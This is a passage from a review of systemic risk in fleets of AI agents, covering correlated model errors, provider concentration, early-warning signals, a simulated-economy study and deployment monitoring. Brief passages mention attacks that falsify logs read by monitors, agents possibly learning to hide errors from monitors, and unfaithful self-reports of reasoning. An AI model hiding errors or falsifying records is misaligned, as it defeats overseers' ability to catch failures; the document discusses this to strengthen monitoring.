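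In other simulations, AI traders behaved less uniformly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences between model families, and its markets approached the expected price less reliably than markets of human traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models and also found a wide range of behaviour. Its mixed markets could swing widely without any outside shock, so variety among agents does not guarantee stability. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), there are still no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market.

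### How closely do models' errors match?

Measured error correlations range from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the task and the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, making the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations between five models' results on 500 calculation problems ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models.

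*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain where the correlation comes from. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their average errors per question had a correlation of 0.83. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, the random differences between its answers were independent. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore removes this random variation but leaves the model's typical error on that question, which other models tended to share.

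Multiple-choice tests can also show how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 60% of the time among 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among another 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on legal questions. These rates depend partly on the questions, since models with little else in common can choose the same wrong answer when it is a tempting one.

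The evidence on capability is mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues found more similar errors among more accurate models in all three of their datasets. Hossain and colleagues found the same on a set of 400 comparisons, where "frontier" means the most capable models available from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI:

| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
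|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The group with the most correlated errors was also the most accurate. An operator who chose judges by their effective number would have picked the mixed group, which made more mistakes. The link between capability and correlated errors was less consistent on a second dataset, where the Gemini models' errors were about as correlated as those of the small models.

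The 15 small estimators show that weak models can make very similar errors too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern to Ross and colleagues. Across 12 models given tasks with an impossible premise, weaker open-weight models had the most similar failures. The five least similar pairs all included the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7. Different failure rates may explain part of this. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 45% of the tasks and the weakest model failed 91%, so the correlation between their failures could not exceed 0.28, even if the weakest model failed every task that Claude Opus 4.7 did.

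It is also unclear whether AI agents are more alike than people are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the models' forecasting errors were three to five times as correlated as human forecasters' errors typically are. But *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that failures of AI-written programs tended to be less correlated than those of human-written ones. In a trading experiment that Nagaraj and Lee summarise, AI agents ignored their own information to follow others in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for finance professionals. That experiment tested copying rather than shared errors, but it is also evidence against a general claim that AI agents behave more uniformly than people.

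Shared errors reduce the benefit of using several models as backups for one another. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Combining five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. On the Colombian legal questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

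Correlation can also cause harm when agents don't interact. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

### Can more agents or more monitoring remove the risk?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that neither can remove the risk from a shared model. In their model, an agent's harm combines separate errors with an occasional shock that hits every agent. In their example, separate errors cause an average harm of 0.15, and a shock with a 3% chance adds 1. In a very large fleet the separate errors average out, so harm per agent is 0.15 in 97% of periods and 1.15 in the other 3%. The overall average is 0.18, but the average over the worst 5% of periods is

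(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) ÷ 5 = 0.75

Adding more agents exposed to the same shock does not lower this figure, but spreading the fleet over several models can. If the agents are divided equally among four models, each with an independent 3% chance of a fault, the average over the worst 5% of periods falls to about 0.43. The benefit depends on the faults being independent, which is plausible for a bad update by one developer but less so for the reasoning errors that many models share.

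The example also shows that measured correlation can fail as a leading indicator when shocks are rare. A shock that occurs on one day in 1,000 has a 91% chance of being absent from 90 days of records. If the agents' errors are otherwise independent, records without a shock give a correlation near 0 and an effective number close to the size of the fleet, with no warning that every agent could fail on the same day.

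The variance floor also applies to monitors. If their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their combined reading cannot fall below r times that of one monitor. For example, five monitors that read the same log will all miss an attack that falsifies it. A sixth monitor would help more if it used a different source of information.

The second part concerns irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Nagaraj and Lee assume that such actions are instantaneous and that monitoring and intervention cannot change how often they occur. If the average rate is 0.01 per year, the chance of at least one such action in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, regardless of monitoring. Only measures that lower the rate, such as denying agents permission to delete the database, can help.

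This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the second assumption is often too strong. If agents behave oddly after an update, an operator can suspend them before any of them does something irreversible. If a shared fault affects agents over an hour rather than all at once, the operator can stop the rest after the first loss.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can control reversible harm if it is fast enough, and that it can also help with irreversible actions that take time to complete. For example, a bank could hold large transfers for an hour and let a monitor cancel suspicious ones. Nagaraj and Lee classify the delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. In practice, monitoring can work, but only if there is a delay long enough for someone to act.

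### What does provider concentration measure?

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, which requires a measure of that dependence. The usual one is provider concentration, the sum of the squared shares of agents that use each provider. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If three providers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is

H = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

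In a large fleet, H is also the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider. This links it to correlation. If errors have a correlation of ρ_same within a provider and ρ_across between providers, the average over all pairs is

ρ = ρ_across + H × (ρ_same − ρ_across)

Concentration therefore matters only to the extent that agents from the same provider are more alike than agents from different providers. The table shows how much a very large fleet gains by moving from one provider to an even split across four, with ρ_same at 0.6.

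| Correlation across providers | Effective number with one provider | Effective number with four equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

H falls from 1 to 0.25 in both rows, but the change helps far less if models from different providers already make similar errors, as the evidence suggests they often do. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Kim, Garg and colleagues did find a small effect of sharing a provider, which raised the chance of choosing the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points in their larger collection.

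Models from different providers can also be very similar. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An index based on providers would count these models as different. It would also miss a prompt template or data feed that customers of several providers share, which is why Nagaraj and Lee propose measuring concentration over models, prompts and tools. In one simulation, concentration did not predict market-wide selling.

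Comparing what models write may predict shared failures better than comparing their providers. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer open-ended questions and used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's answers shared. On separate tests, they calculated how often each pair made the same mistake, beyond what chance would explain. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the maximum possible agreement, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The score barely changed with differences in the meaning of the models' answers. The compression measure is only a modest predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for capability and meaning.

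Provider concentration is more directly useful for measuring the risk of failures that affect a whole provider, such as an outage. If half of the agents depend on one provider and have no backup, an outage at that provider stops half of the fleet, even if those agents otherwise never make the same error.

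## Which measures predict instability in advance?

The most direct comparison so far used 240 simulated economies. In it, the best predictor of large market falls was the volatility of AI agents' combined trades, adjusted for market volatility and for how strongly trades move prices. Provider concentration had no predictive value. The best predictor had an advantage, however, because it comes from the same price model that generated the data. General warning signs, such as slower recovery from small shocks, can be used without a model of how the system works, but they produce many false alarms.

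### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change moves a system abruptly into a different state. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes warning signs of tipping points that are similar across ecosystems, the climate, the brain and financial markets. Most of these signs come from critical slowing down, which means that a system takes longer to recover from a small disturbance the closer it is to the threshold. Timing how long a computing service takes to recover from a test shock measures this directly.

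An operator doesn't have to cause the disturbances, because random ones occur all the time. Let y be the deviation of some quantity, such as the length of a queue, from its normal level. In the simplest model, a fraction φ (phi) of the deviation remains after each time step, and a new random disturbance adds to it:

next y = φy + new disturbance

φ is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each observation and the next. If agents' reactions are the only thing that carries a disturbance forward, and each round of reactions takes one time step, φ equals the loop gain.

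While conditions are steady, the variance V of the deviations stays the same from one step to the next. The part that remains from the previous step has a variance of φ²V, and the new disturbance adds its own variance, σ². So V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

| φ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Time steps until half of a disturbance has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
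| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 |

Autocorrelation and variance therefore both rise near the threshold, even if the disturbances stay the same size. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population, such as a fish stock. Raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 brought the population close to collapse. Autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation grew almost sixfold.

*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same pattern in a mathematical model of coordination. As coupling approaches the limit of stability, disagreement takes longer to die out, and its variance and autocorrelation rise. An operator who can't measure coupling could therefore monitor how long agents' disagreements last.

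The changes can be hard to detect. An operator needs roughly 460 observations before the change and as many after it to tell a φ of 0.9 from one of 0.95 with reasonable confidence. A service that records its queue every minute collects that many in eight hours, but a company that counts completed projects once a day needs 15 months.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that totals can also hide the change, because the stable parts of a system mask the unstable part. Suppose ten separate groups of agents each have a φ of 0.5, and φ then rises to 0.95 in one of them. The variance of that group's output becomes 7.7 times as large, but the variance of the total rises by only 67%. Monitoring each group separately would reveal the problem sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

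### Why these signs often fail

Critical slowing down can signal only a gradual approach to a threshold. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a rare extreme shock, or a sudden and lasting change in conditions, can cause a crisis without it. A faulty model update that reaches every agent at once would be such a change. Retry storms are also hard to detect this way, because everyday fluctuations are too small to trigger the retry loop and so don't reveal its strength. Conversely, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems slow down without undergoing an abrupt shift.

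Instability is especially hard to predict in markets. According to Scheffer and colleagues, some major market events follow rising volatility and others follow unusual calm. Traders who discover a reliable warning sign can also profit from it, and their trades then remove the pattern. AI agents that trade on published research could remove such patterns quickly.

Much of the evidence for such signs also comes from cases that researchers chose because a crisis had occurred. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. Cases chosen this way can show what share of crises came after a warning sign, but not what share of warning signs were followed by a crisis. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare confusing the two to a mistake in criminal trials,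 where a prosecutor argues that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence.

To measure the effect of this mistake, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions. It was not approaching any threshold, but chance occasionally drove it to extinction. In the 266 runs that collapsed, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before the collapse more than they did in the simulations as a whole. This is because a population far from its normal level usually gets pulled back, so a chance collapse requires many steps in the same direction in quick succession. Those steps make neighbouring observations similar and spread the observations over a wide range, which looks like critical slowing down.

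Boettiger and Hastings count a warning before a chance collapse as a false alarm, even though the collapse followed, because the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the forecast was made. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching threshold to the same 266 runs raised no false alarms, though they caution that it could do so in other cases.

False alarms are common even under favourable conditions. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) tested a variance-based alarm set to catch 90% of simulated transitions and found a false-alarm rate of 49%. At those rates, if one week in 200 precedes a crisis, fewer than 1% of weekly alarms would be correct.

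In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied honeybee colonies in the field, some of which later collapsed. Mathematical models of colonies have a threshold with critical slowing down, and temperature records from the real hives contained the expected trends. But these trends did little to separate the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A simpler measure, a fall in average temperature, did slightly better but was still a modest predictor. Ordinary market data similarly did better than VPIN.

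### What repeated runs can add

Researchers can run a group of AI agents many times from the same starting point, which they can't do with a historical crisis. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with repeated runs avoid the selection problem, because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs in *Human Values Matter* to estimate how far a group was from collapse. They simulated a community of 25 agents that ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and had to gather resources to survive. For each population size, they calculated the average change in population over the next day. This change was zero at two sizes. The community tended to return to the larger size, and tended to collapse if it fell below the smaller one. The gap between the two sizes was about 19 agents under normal instructions. It shrank to about 5 when the instructions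 made agents less benevolent, so losing six agents could then be enough to start a collapse.

This gap is easier to interpret than autocorrelation because it is measured in agents. But estimating it takes many runs, including some that collapse, so an operator would need an accurate simulation of the deployment. Zhang and colleagues also compared communities with fixed instructions and didn't test whether the gap shrinks before a collapse within a single run.

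Repeated runs can also show that part of an outcome is unpredictable. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the totals became extreme and hard to predict, and depended less on the songs' own appeal. The agents were generally much more prone to herding than people, and their cascades corrected themselves less. An operator of such a system might be able to predict that a few songs will dominate, but not which ones.

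Other proposals monitor a single run as it happens. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a model that checks a team of agents after each step and either lets them continue or raises an alarm, identifying the error and the agent responsible. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning how the content of messages and the shape of the communication network normally change together, and treating departures from this pattern as warnings. Such monitors could catch a plausible-looking error that leaves queues and error rates unchanged. But they have to keep up with the agents, and *AgentForesight* warns that agents might learn to hide decisive errors from them.

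### How early are the causes in place?

A measure can warn of a crisis only once there is something to detect. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) investigated how early the causes of a crisis appear by tracing crises in simulated societies back to individual actions. The agents ran on five small or older language models. Tang and colleagues analysed five runs per model in each simulation, and every run ended in an extreme event.

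The researchers divided responsibility among the actions using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose agents A and B each make a large sale before a crash. If the researchers rerun the simulation with both sales replaced by safe actions, the final risk is 0. The risk is 2 with only A's sale restored, 1 with only B's, and 9 with both. A's sale adds 2 if it is restored before B's and 8 if it is restored after, so its score is the average, 5. B's sale adds 1 or 7, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the total risk of 9.

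A typical run of the economic simulation has about 340 actions, too many to try in every combination, so Tang and colleagues used 1,000 random samples. In small tests, this sampling gave nearly the same scores as the exact calculation. The table shows the range of averages across the five models.

| Simulation | Extreme event | Share of the run left once 90% of the risk had built up | Concentration of risk among agents |
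|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, 10 agents | Highly unpredictable inflation | 46–79% | 0.46–0.61 |
| Market, 10 agents | Highly volatile share index | 3–22% | 0.43–0.51 |
| Social network, 20 agents | Sharply divided beliefs | 0–2% | 0.33–0.40 |

In the economy, most of the risk was in place 16 to 27 steps before the event. In the market, with three of the five models, it was in place only about one step before. On the social network, the risk built up almost at the moment of the event. A measure that gives useful warning in a slow economy may therefore give it too late in a fast market, even if it is perfectly accurate.

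The last column is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if one agent contributes everything. Ten agents would score 0.5 if five contributed equally and the other five contributed nothing. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. In the economy and the market, a minority of agents carried much of the risk, but the concentration was moderate.

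The coefficient also ignores whether a contribution raised or lowered the risk. If contributions were drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on zero, the coefficient would be about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The social network's scores are no higher than that, so they are not evidence that a few agents were responsible.

The scores identify actions that mattered. With GPT-4o mini, replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones cut the final risk by 45% in the economy and 60% in the market. Replacing ten random actions cut it by 8% and 1%.

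But the method can explain events only after they happen. It needs a complete record up to the event, a simulator that can replay it and a list of safe alternatives. The study also left out runs that ended well, and the same early actions might be just as common in those. Tang and colleagues found that the agents with the most influence on risk were often the most erratic, but they measured how erratic an agent was from its Shapley scores, which can't be calculated until the event is over.

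### A test on 240 simulated economies

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested how well several measures forecast instability. The study simulates AI agents that manage investments for clients. Each agent uses one provider's model to assess 20 shares, and moves the client's money towards the ones it favours. For many clients, automatic risk rules also cut holdings when volatility rises or losses pass a limit. The agents' trades move prices, and the new prices feed back into the risk rules. All other price changes come from real US share returns between 1990 and 2022.

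Kohli tested how well each measure predicted the tail loss, which is the five-day market fall caused by the agents' own trades that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. Each of the 240 economies ran for five years with random settings, including the share of the market that agents managed (0.5% to 15%) and the number of providers (two to ten). Kohli calculated each measure from the first half of the run and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half, fitting the relationship on 160 economies and testing it on the other 80.

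Kohli's own candidate, the fragility index, combines four quantities:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × v × √s ÷ (1 − κ)

- Y is how strongly trades of a given size move prices.
- v is the daily volatility of the market.
- s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined net trades, as a fraction of daily trading volume.
- κ (kappa) is the loop gain. Kohli estimates it by multiplying the effect of agents' trades on the same day's prices by the effect of prices on the next day's trades.

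The square root reflects the common finding that a trade four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. If Y is 1, v is 1% and s is 4%, the index is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with no feedback, 21 with a loop gain of 0.06 and 40 with a loop gain of 0.5.

| Measure from the first half | R² on the 80 held-out economies | Average error, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 | 39 |
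| Fragility index without loop gain | 0.56 | 39 |
| Volatility of agents' combined trades (s) | 0.35 | 49 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 | 51 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 | 55 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 | 60 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 | 59 |

The index ranked the economies well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between its values and later tail losses. It was less accurate at predicting the size of the losses. Its average error of 39 basis points was large compared with the median tail loss of 87, but a third smaller than the error of 59 from provider concentration, which was no better than guessing.

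Dropping the loop gain made no difference because feedback was weak in these economies. Even in a separate version with unusually strong feedback, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which raises the index by about 6%. Feedback is weak mainly because of the square root, which makes each further sale move the price less as selling accumulates, so cascades fade out.

This doesn't show that operators can ignore loop gain. In another check, Kohli assumed that buyers retreat when markets become volatile, so the same trades move prices further. When volatility could multiply the effect of trades by up to three, one of three economies collapsed. The 240 economies probably contained few such cases, which are where loop gain should matter most.

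Economies whose agents held more correlated views tended to have smaller tail losses, so the correlation was somewhat predictive, though one might expect the opposite relationship. Most views in the simulation concern which shares to prefer. Agents that share a view buy and sell the same shares, which moves money between shares but takes little out of the market. The whole market falls when many agents cut their total holdings at once, which in the simulation happens mainly because of the risk rules.

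### When does provider concentration matter?

Concentration had a large effect when something went wrong at one provider. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as an attack on its data might, and compared the result with an identical economy without the error.

| Agents affected | Largest market fall caused by the error |
|---|---|
| All agents of one provider with about 80% of the market | 105 basis points |
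| All agents of one provider with 40% | 67 basis points |
| All agents of one provider with 10% | 19 basis points |
| All agents, with one dominant provider | 122 basis points |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 128 basis points |

Using more providers limits the damage from one provider's error but doesn't protect against an error they all share. It also creates more chances for failure. If every provider is equally likely to fail, ten equal providers would cause ten falls of 19 basis points, or 190 in total, for each fall of 105 caused by a dominant provider. Diversification therefore makes the worst case milder but doesn't reduce the total damage.

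Provider concentration did not predict instability in the 240 economies because none of them included a provider failure. Real records without a provider failure would be misleading in the same way.

### Which remedies reduced the tail loss?

Kohli also tested each remedy by running the same economy with and without it, using identical background prices, clients and views. The ranges are 95% intervals.

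| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% (±5) |
| More personalised views for each client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A daily limit on agents' combined trades after heavy trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
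| The last three remedies together | −63% (±4) |

Remedies worked only when they changed how agents trade rather than their views. Random variation in agents' views was harmful because it caused a lot of pointless trading, which cost clients about 2.3% a year.

Combining remedies also made the trading limit less disruptive. The limit applied on about 15% of days on its own, but on only 0.7% of days when Kohli also spread trades out and varied the risk rules. The combination reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients.

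The best remedy depended on the type of risk rule. When every agent cut its holdings in response to volatility, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19%. When every agent responded to losses instead, spreading trades reduced the tail loss by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite pairing of remedies and rules, which is a good reason to test a remedy in a full simulation before requiring it.

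When Kohli replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. With the combined remedies, the extra fall in 2020 was about 2.5 points, but this figure comes from three runs and is very uncertain.

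### How far can the result be trusted?

The fragility index had a built-in advantage because Kohli derived it from the simulation's own price model. All 240 economies used the same form of square-root rule for the effect of trades on prices, though their settings varied widely. In a real market with a different rule, the index might lose much of its lead over simpler measures. A fairer test would calculate it in a market simulation built by someone else.

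The comparison also left out two obvious baselines, market volatility alone and the tail loss in the first half. Volatility is part of the index, so without a separate score for it, readers can't tell how much the rest of the formula adds. Past tail losses might predict later ones as well as the index does, although a regulator would find it hard to separate the falls that agents caused from other falls.

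Each economy's settings also stayed the same for all five years, so the index identified economies that were fragile throughout. This helps decide which market to inspect first, but it does not show that the index rises before a crash, which is the kind of warning critical slowing down is supposed to give. A researcher could test that by slowly increasing the agents' share of the market within each run and checking whether the index, autocorrelation or plain volatility gives the earliest reliable warning.

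Finally, the simulated traders follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the correlation between their views using measurements of real models, but assumed that ordinary views concern individual shares. Language-model agents might all read the same alarming news and decide to sell everything. The error that reached all agents had roughly this effect and caused a market-wide fall without any change in provider concentration. The importance of similar views depends on how often real agents would behave this way, which is still unknown.

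### Are shared models the main danger?

Kohli's results seem to contradict the argument that shared models are the main source of systemic risk. Ross and colleagues, and Nagaraj and Lee, base that argument on the variance floor. Kohli accepts the floor and calculates that, with today's shares of the consumer chatbot market, clients' views would be equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. If a very large number of providers had equal shares, the figure would rise only to 3.5.

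Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fault that harms every agent on the same model, and Kohli's test of a provider error confirms that the damage grows with the provider's share. The fragility index predicts ordinary market-wide selling, which in the simulation comes from similar risk rules. Two fleets that use entirely different models could still sell together if their risk rules have the same limits.

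Similar views also contribute to a third outcome, crowding into the same individual shares. When Kohli let agents place larger bets on their views, the price distortions between shares grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while the tail loss for the whole market hardly changed. Kohli recommends more varied models to reduce crowding, but in the simulations, replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the distortions by only 1% to 5%, because the models' views were still correlated across providers. More personalised views reduced the distortions by 10% to 15%, but slightly increased market-wide selling.

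## What can be measured in a running deployment?

A company that runs every agent in a system can calculate almost all the measures in the earlier sections, but only for its own agents. A model provider can compare thousands of customers, but it often doesn't know what their agents did with the model's output. A public supervisor usually has neither logs nor prompts, so it has to rely on surveys, market data and whatever totals firms report.

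| Observer | Records | Measures it can calculate | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of all the agents | Actions, messages, shared files, queues | Conflict rate, branching ratio, cascade depth, recovery time, error correlation among its own agents | Other firms' agents and other users of the same model |
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, request times, model versions | Similarity of outputs across customers, simultaneous errors and surges | Results of the agents' actions, rival providers' customers |
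| Public supervisor | Surveys, incident reports, market transactions | Provider concentration, volatility, agents' total trading if firms report it | Which agent caused which action, and why |

### What an operator needs to record

The most useful record is a causal trace, which links each action to the inputs that led to it. Suppose agent A writes a wrong price into a file at 10:02. Agent B reads the file and sends a quote at 10:06, and agent C relies on the quote to place an order at 10:11. The operator can trace the order back through the quote to the file in two steps, so the cascade depth is two. The timestamps show that the error took nine minutes to become an order, so a check that runs every half hour would probably come too late.

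In its 2026 report, the Gradient Institute recommends that the trace include messages, intermediate outputs and the context of each action. It also says every running copy of an agent should have its own identity, because otherwise 20 copies that each fail once look like one agent that fails 20 times. Finally, it recommends recording how an agent interpreted each message, because an agent can invent a detail the sender never supplied.

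An agent's account of its own reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of what it read. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, warns that such accounts may not reflect how the model reached its output. To test whether an input affected an agent's output, an operator can rerun the step several times with the input and several times without it.

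Gaps in the trace make a system look safer than it is. Suppose other failures trigger 90% of all failures, so the branching ratio is 0.9 and the mean cascade size is 10. If the trace misses one link in five, only 72% of failures appear to have a cause inside the system. The estimates are then 0.72 for the branching ratio and 3.6 for the mean cascade size.

To find these gaps, the operator needs a register of shared resources that lists everything two or more agents can read, change or use up. It should include files, memory, credentials, data feeds, computing quotas, prompts and model versions. In the experiment with the imaginary contact list, agents could pick up the false belief from an empty file without any agent having to send a message about it, so a log of messages alone would not have shown the link. Quotas also connect agents that never communicate. The Gradient Institute gives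 the example of a team with a fixed daily allowance of requests to an outside service. If some agents use up the allowance early, all of them stall, including those that made few requests.

A company can also wrongly assume that it runs every agent. If a customer starts using an agent to deal with the company's service agent, the system then includes an agent whose logs the company can't read. On a platform that several companies share, each company's trace covers only its own part of the system. The Gradient Institute proposes that such companies use common agent identities and digitally sign their parts of the log, so that an investigator can join the parts together. A signature proves that a company stands by its record, but the record could still be false.

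### Planting small faults

Fault injection lets an operator measure coupling without waiting for an accident. The Gradient Institute suggests introducing faults wherever agents hand over work or use memory, tools and outside services. A fault might be a delayed answer, a malformed message or two tools that give contradictory results.

Suppose an operator plants a harmless false figure in one agent's output 100 times, and other agents directly adopt it 60 times in total. The estimated branching ratio is 0.6. If the adoptions are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.75, which corresponds to an average cascade size of between 1.8 and 4. The test needs more trials when the ratio is near the threshold of 1. With an estimate of 0.9, ruling out a true value above 1 would take about 350 trials.

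The same trials can measure recovery time, which may reveal lost capacity before load or error rates do. Most of these trials should run in an isolated copy of the system, where an operator can also plant several faults at once.

Planted faults can test human reviewers too. The Gradient Institute recommends adding known errors to the queue of actions awaiting approval, then comparing the share that reviewers catch at their normal workload with the share they catch when they have plenty of time. If they catch 45 of 50 with plenty of time but only 20 of 50 at their normal workload, the main problem is their workload rather than their knowledge.

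### Staged trials

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated test environment, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage checks the conclusions of the one before, and a discrepancy is a reason to investigate before going further. They caution that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination problems.

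A pilot can also look safe only because it is small. Suppose the loop gain would be 1.2 if a company's whole fleet reacted to the same price. If loop gain is proportional to the number of agents, a pilot with 5% of the fleet has a loop gain of 0.06 and enlarges a disturbance by 6%. The operator can learn more by expanding in steps. Loop gains of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24 at 5%, 10% and 20% of the fleet would suggest that the system becomes unstable at about 83% of the fleet.

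However, measurement errors grow in the same proportion. If the loop gain at 20% of the fleet is 0.24, give or take 0.06, the projection for the whole fleet runs from 0.9 to 1.5, so the operator would still not know whether full deployment is stable.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and the real system. For example, a simulated rate of 0.2% and a factor of 5 give an expected rate of 1%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and it should be larger when the real system is complex.

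This rule doesn't work for rare failures, because multiplying a simulated rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. Multiplying the highest rate that the test can't rule out would be safer. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation could still be about 1%, and a factor of 5 raises that to about 5%. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of failures as proof of safety, and recommend looking for rare failures with deliberate faults and hostile inputs rather than with more runs under normal conditions.

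### Is the measurement valid?

An estimate of coupling from planted faults can be precise and still support the wrong conclusion. Reid and colleagues list five kinds of validity to check, and all five apply here.

| Kind of validity | Question | How a coupling test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | It includes broken tools but no plausible false statements |
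| Criterion | Do the results agree with real outcomes? | Systems with low estimates have as many real cascades as others |
| Construct | Does the number measure the intended quantity? | It counts agents that mention an error only to reject it |
| External | Do the results carry over to deployment? | Test agents start with empty memories, but real ones have months of notes |
| Consequential | What happens if the interpretation is wrong? | A misleadingly low estimate persuades managers to let the agents make payments |

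Criterion validity is probably the hardest kind of validity to establish, because it requires records of many real cascades, including small ones. According to the Gradient Institute, public databases of AI incidents mostly contain dramatic public failures, while companies seldom report the subtler ones they discover internally. Until that changes, most operators can check their estimates only against their own incidents.

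### What a model provider can see

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives the prompts and request times of many customers. If its agreements with them allow it to analyse this data, it can detect shared errors that are too small for any one customer to notice.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have about 10 failed tasks a day, with a typical variation of 3. After a model update, each has 12. No company would find that unusual, but the provider's total rises from 10,000 to 12,000. If failures at different companies are normally unrelated, that total typically varies by only about 100, so the increase is 20 times the typical variation. The provider could limit the damage by giving the update to a small share of customers first and comparing their failures with everyone else's.

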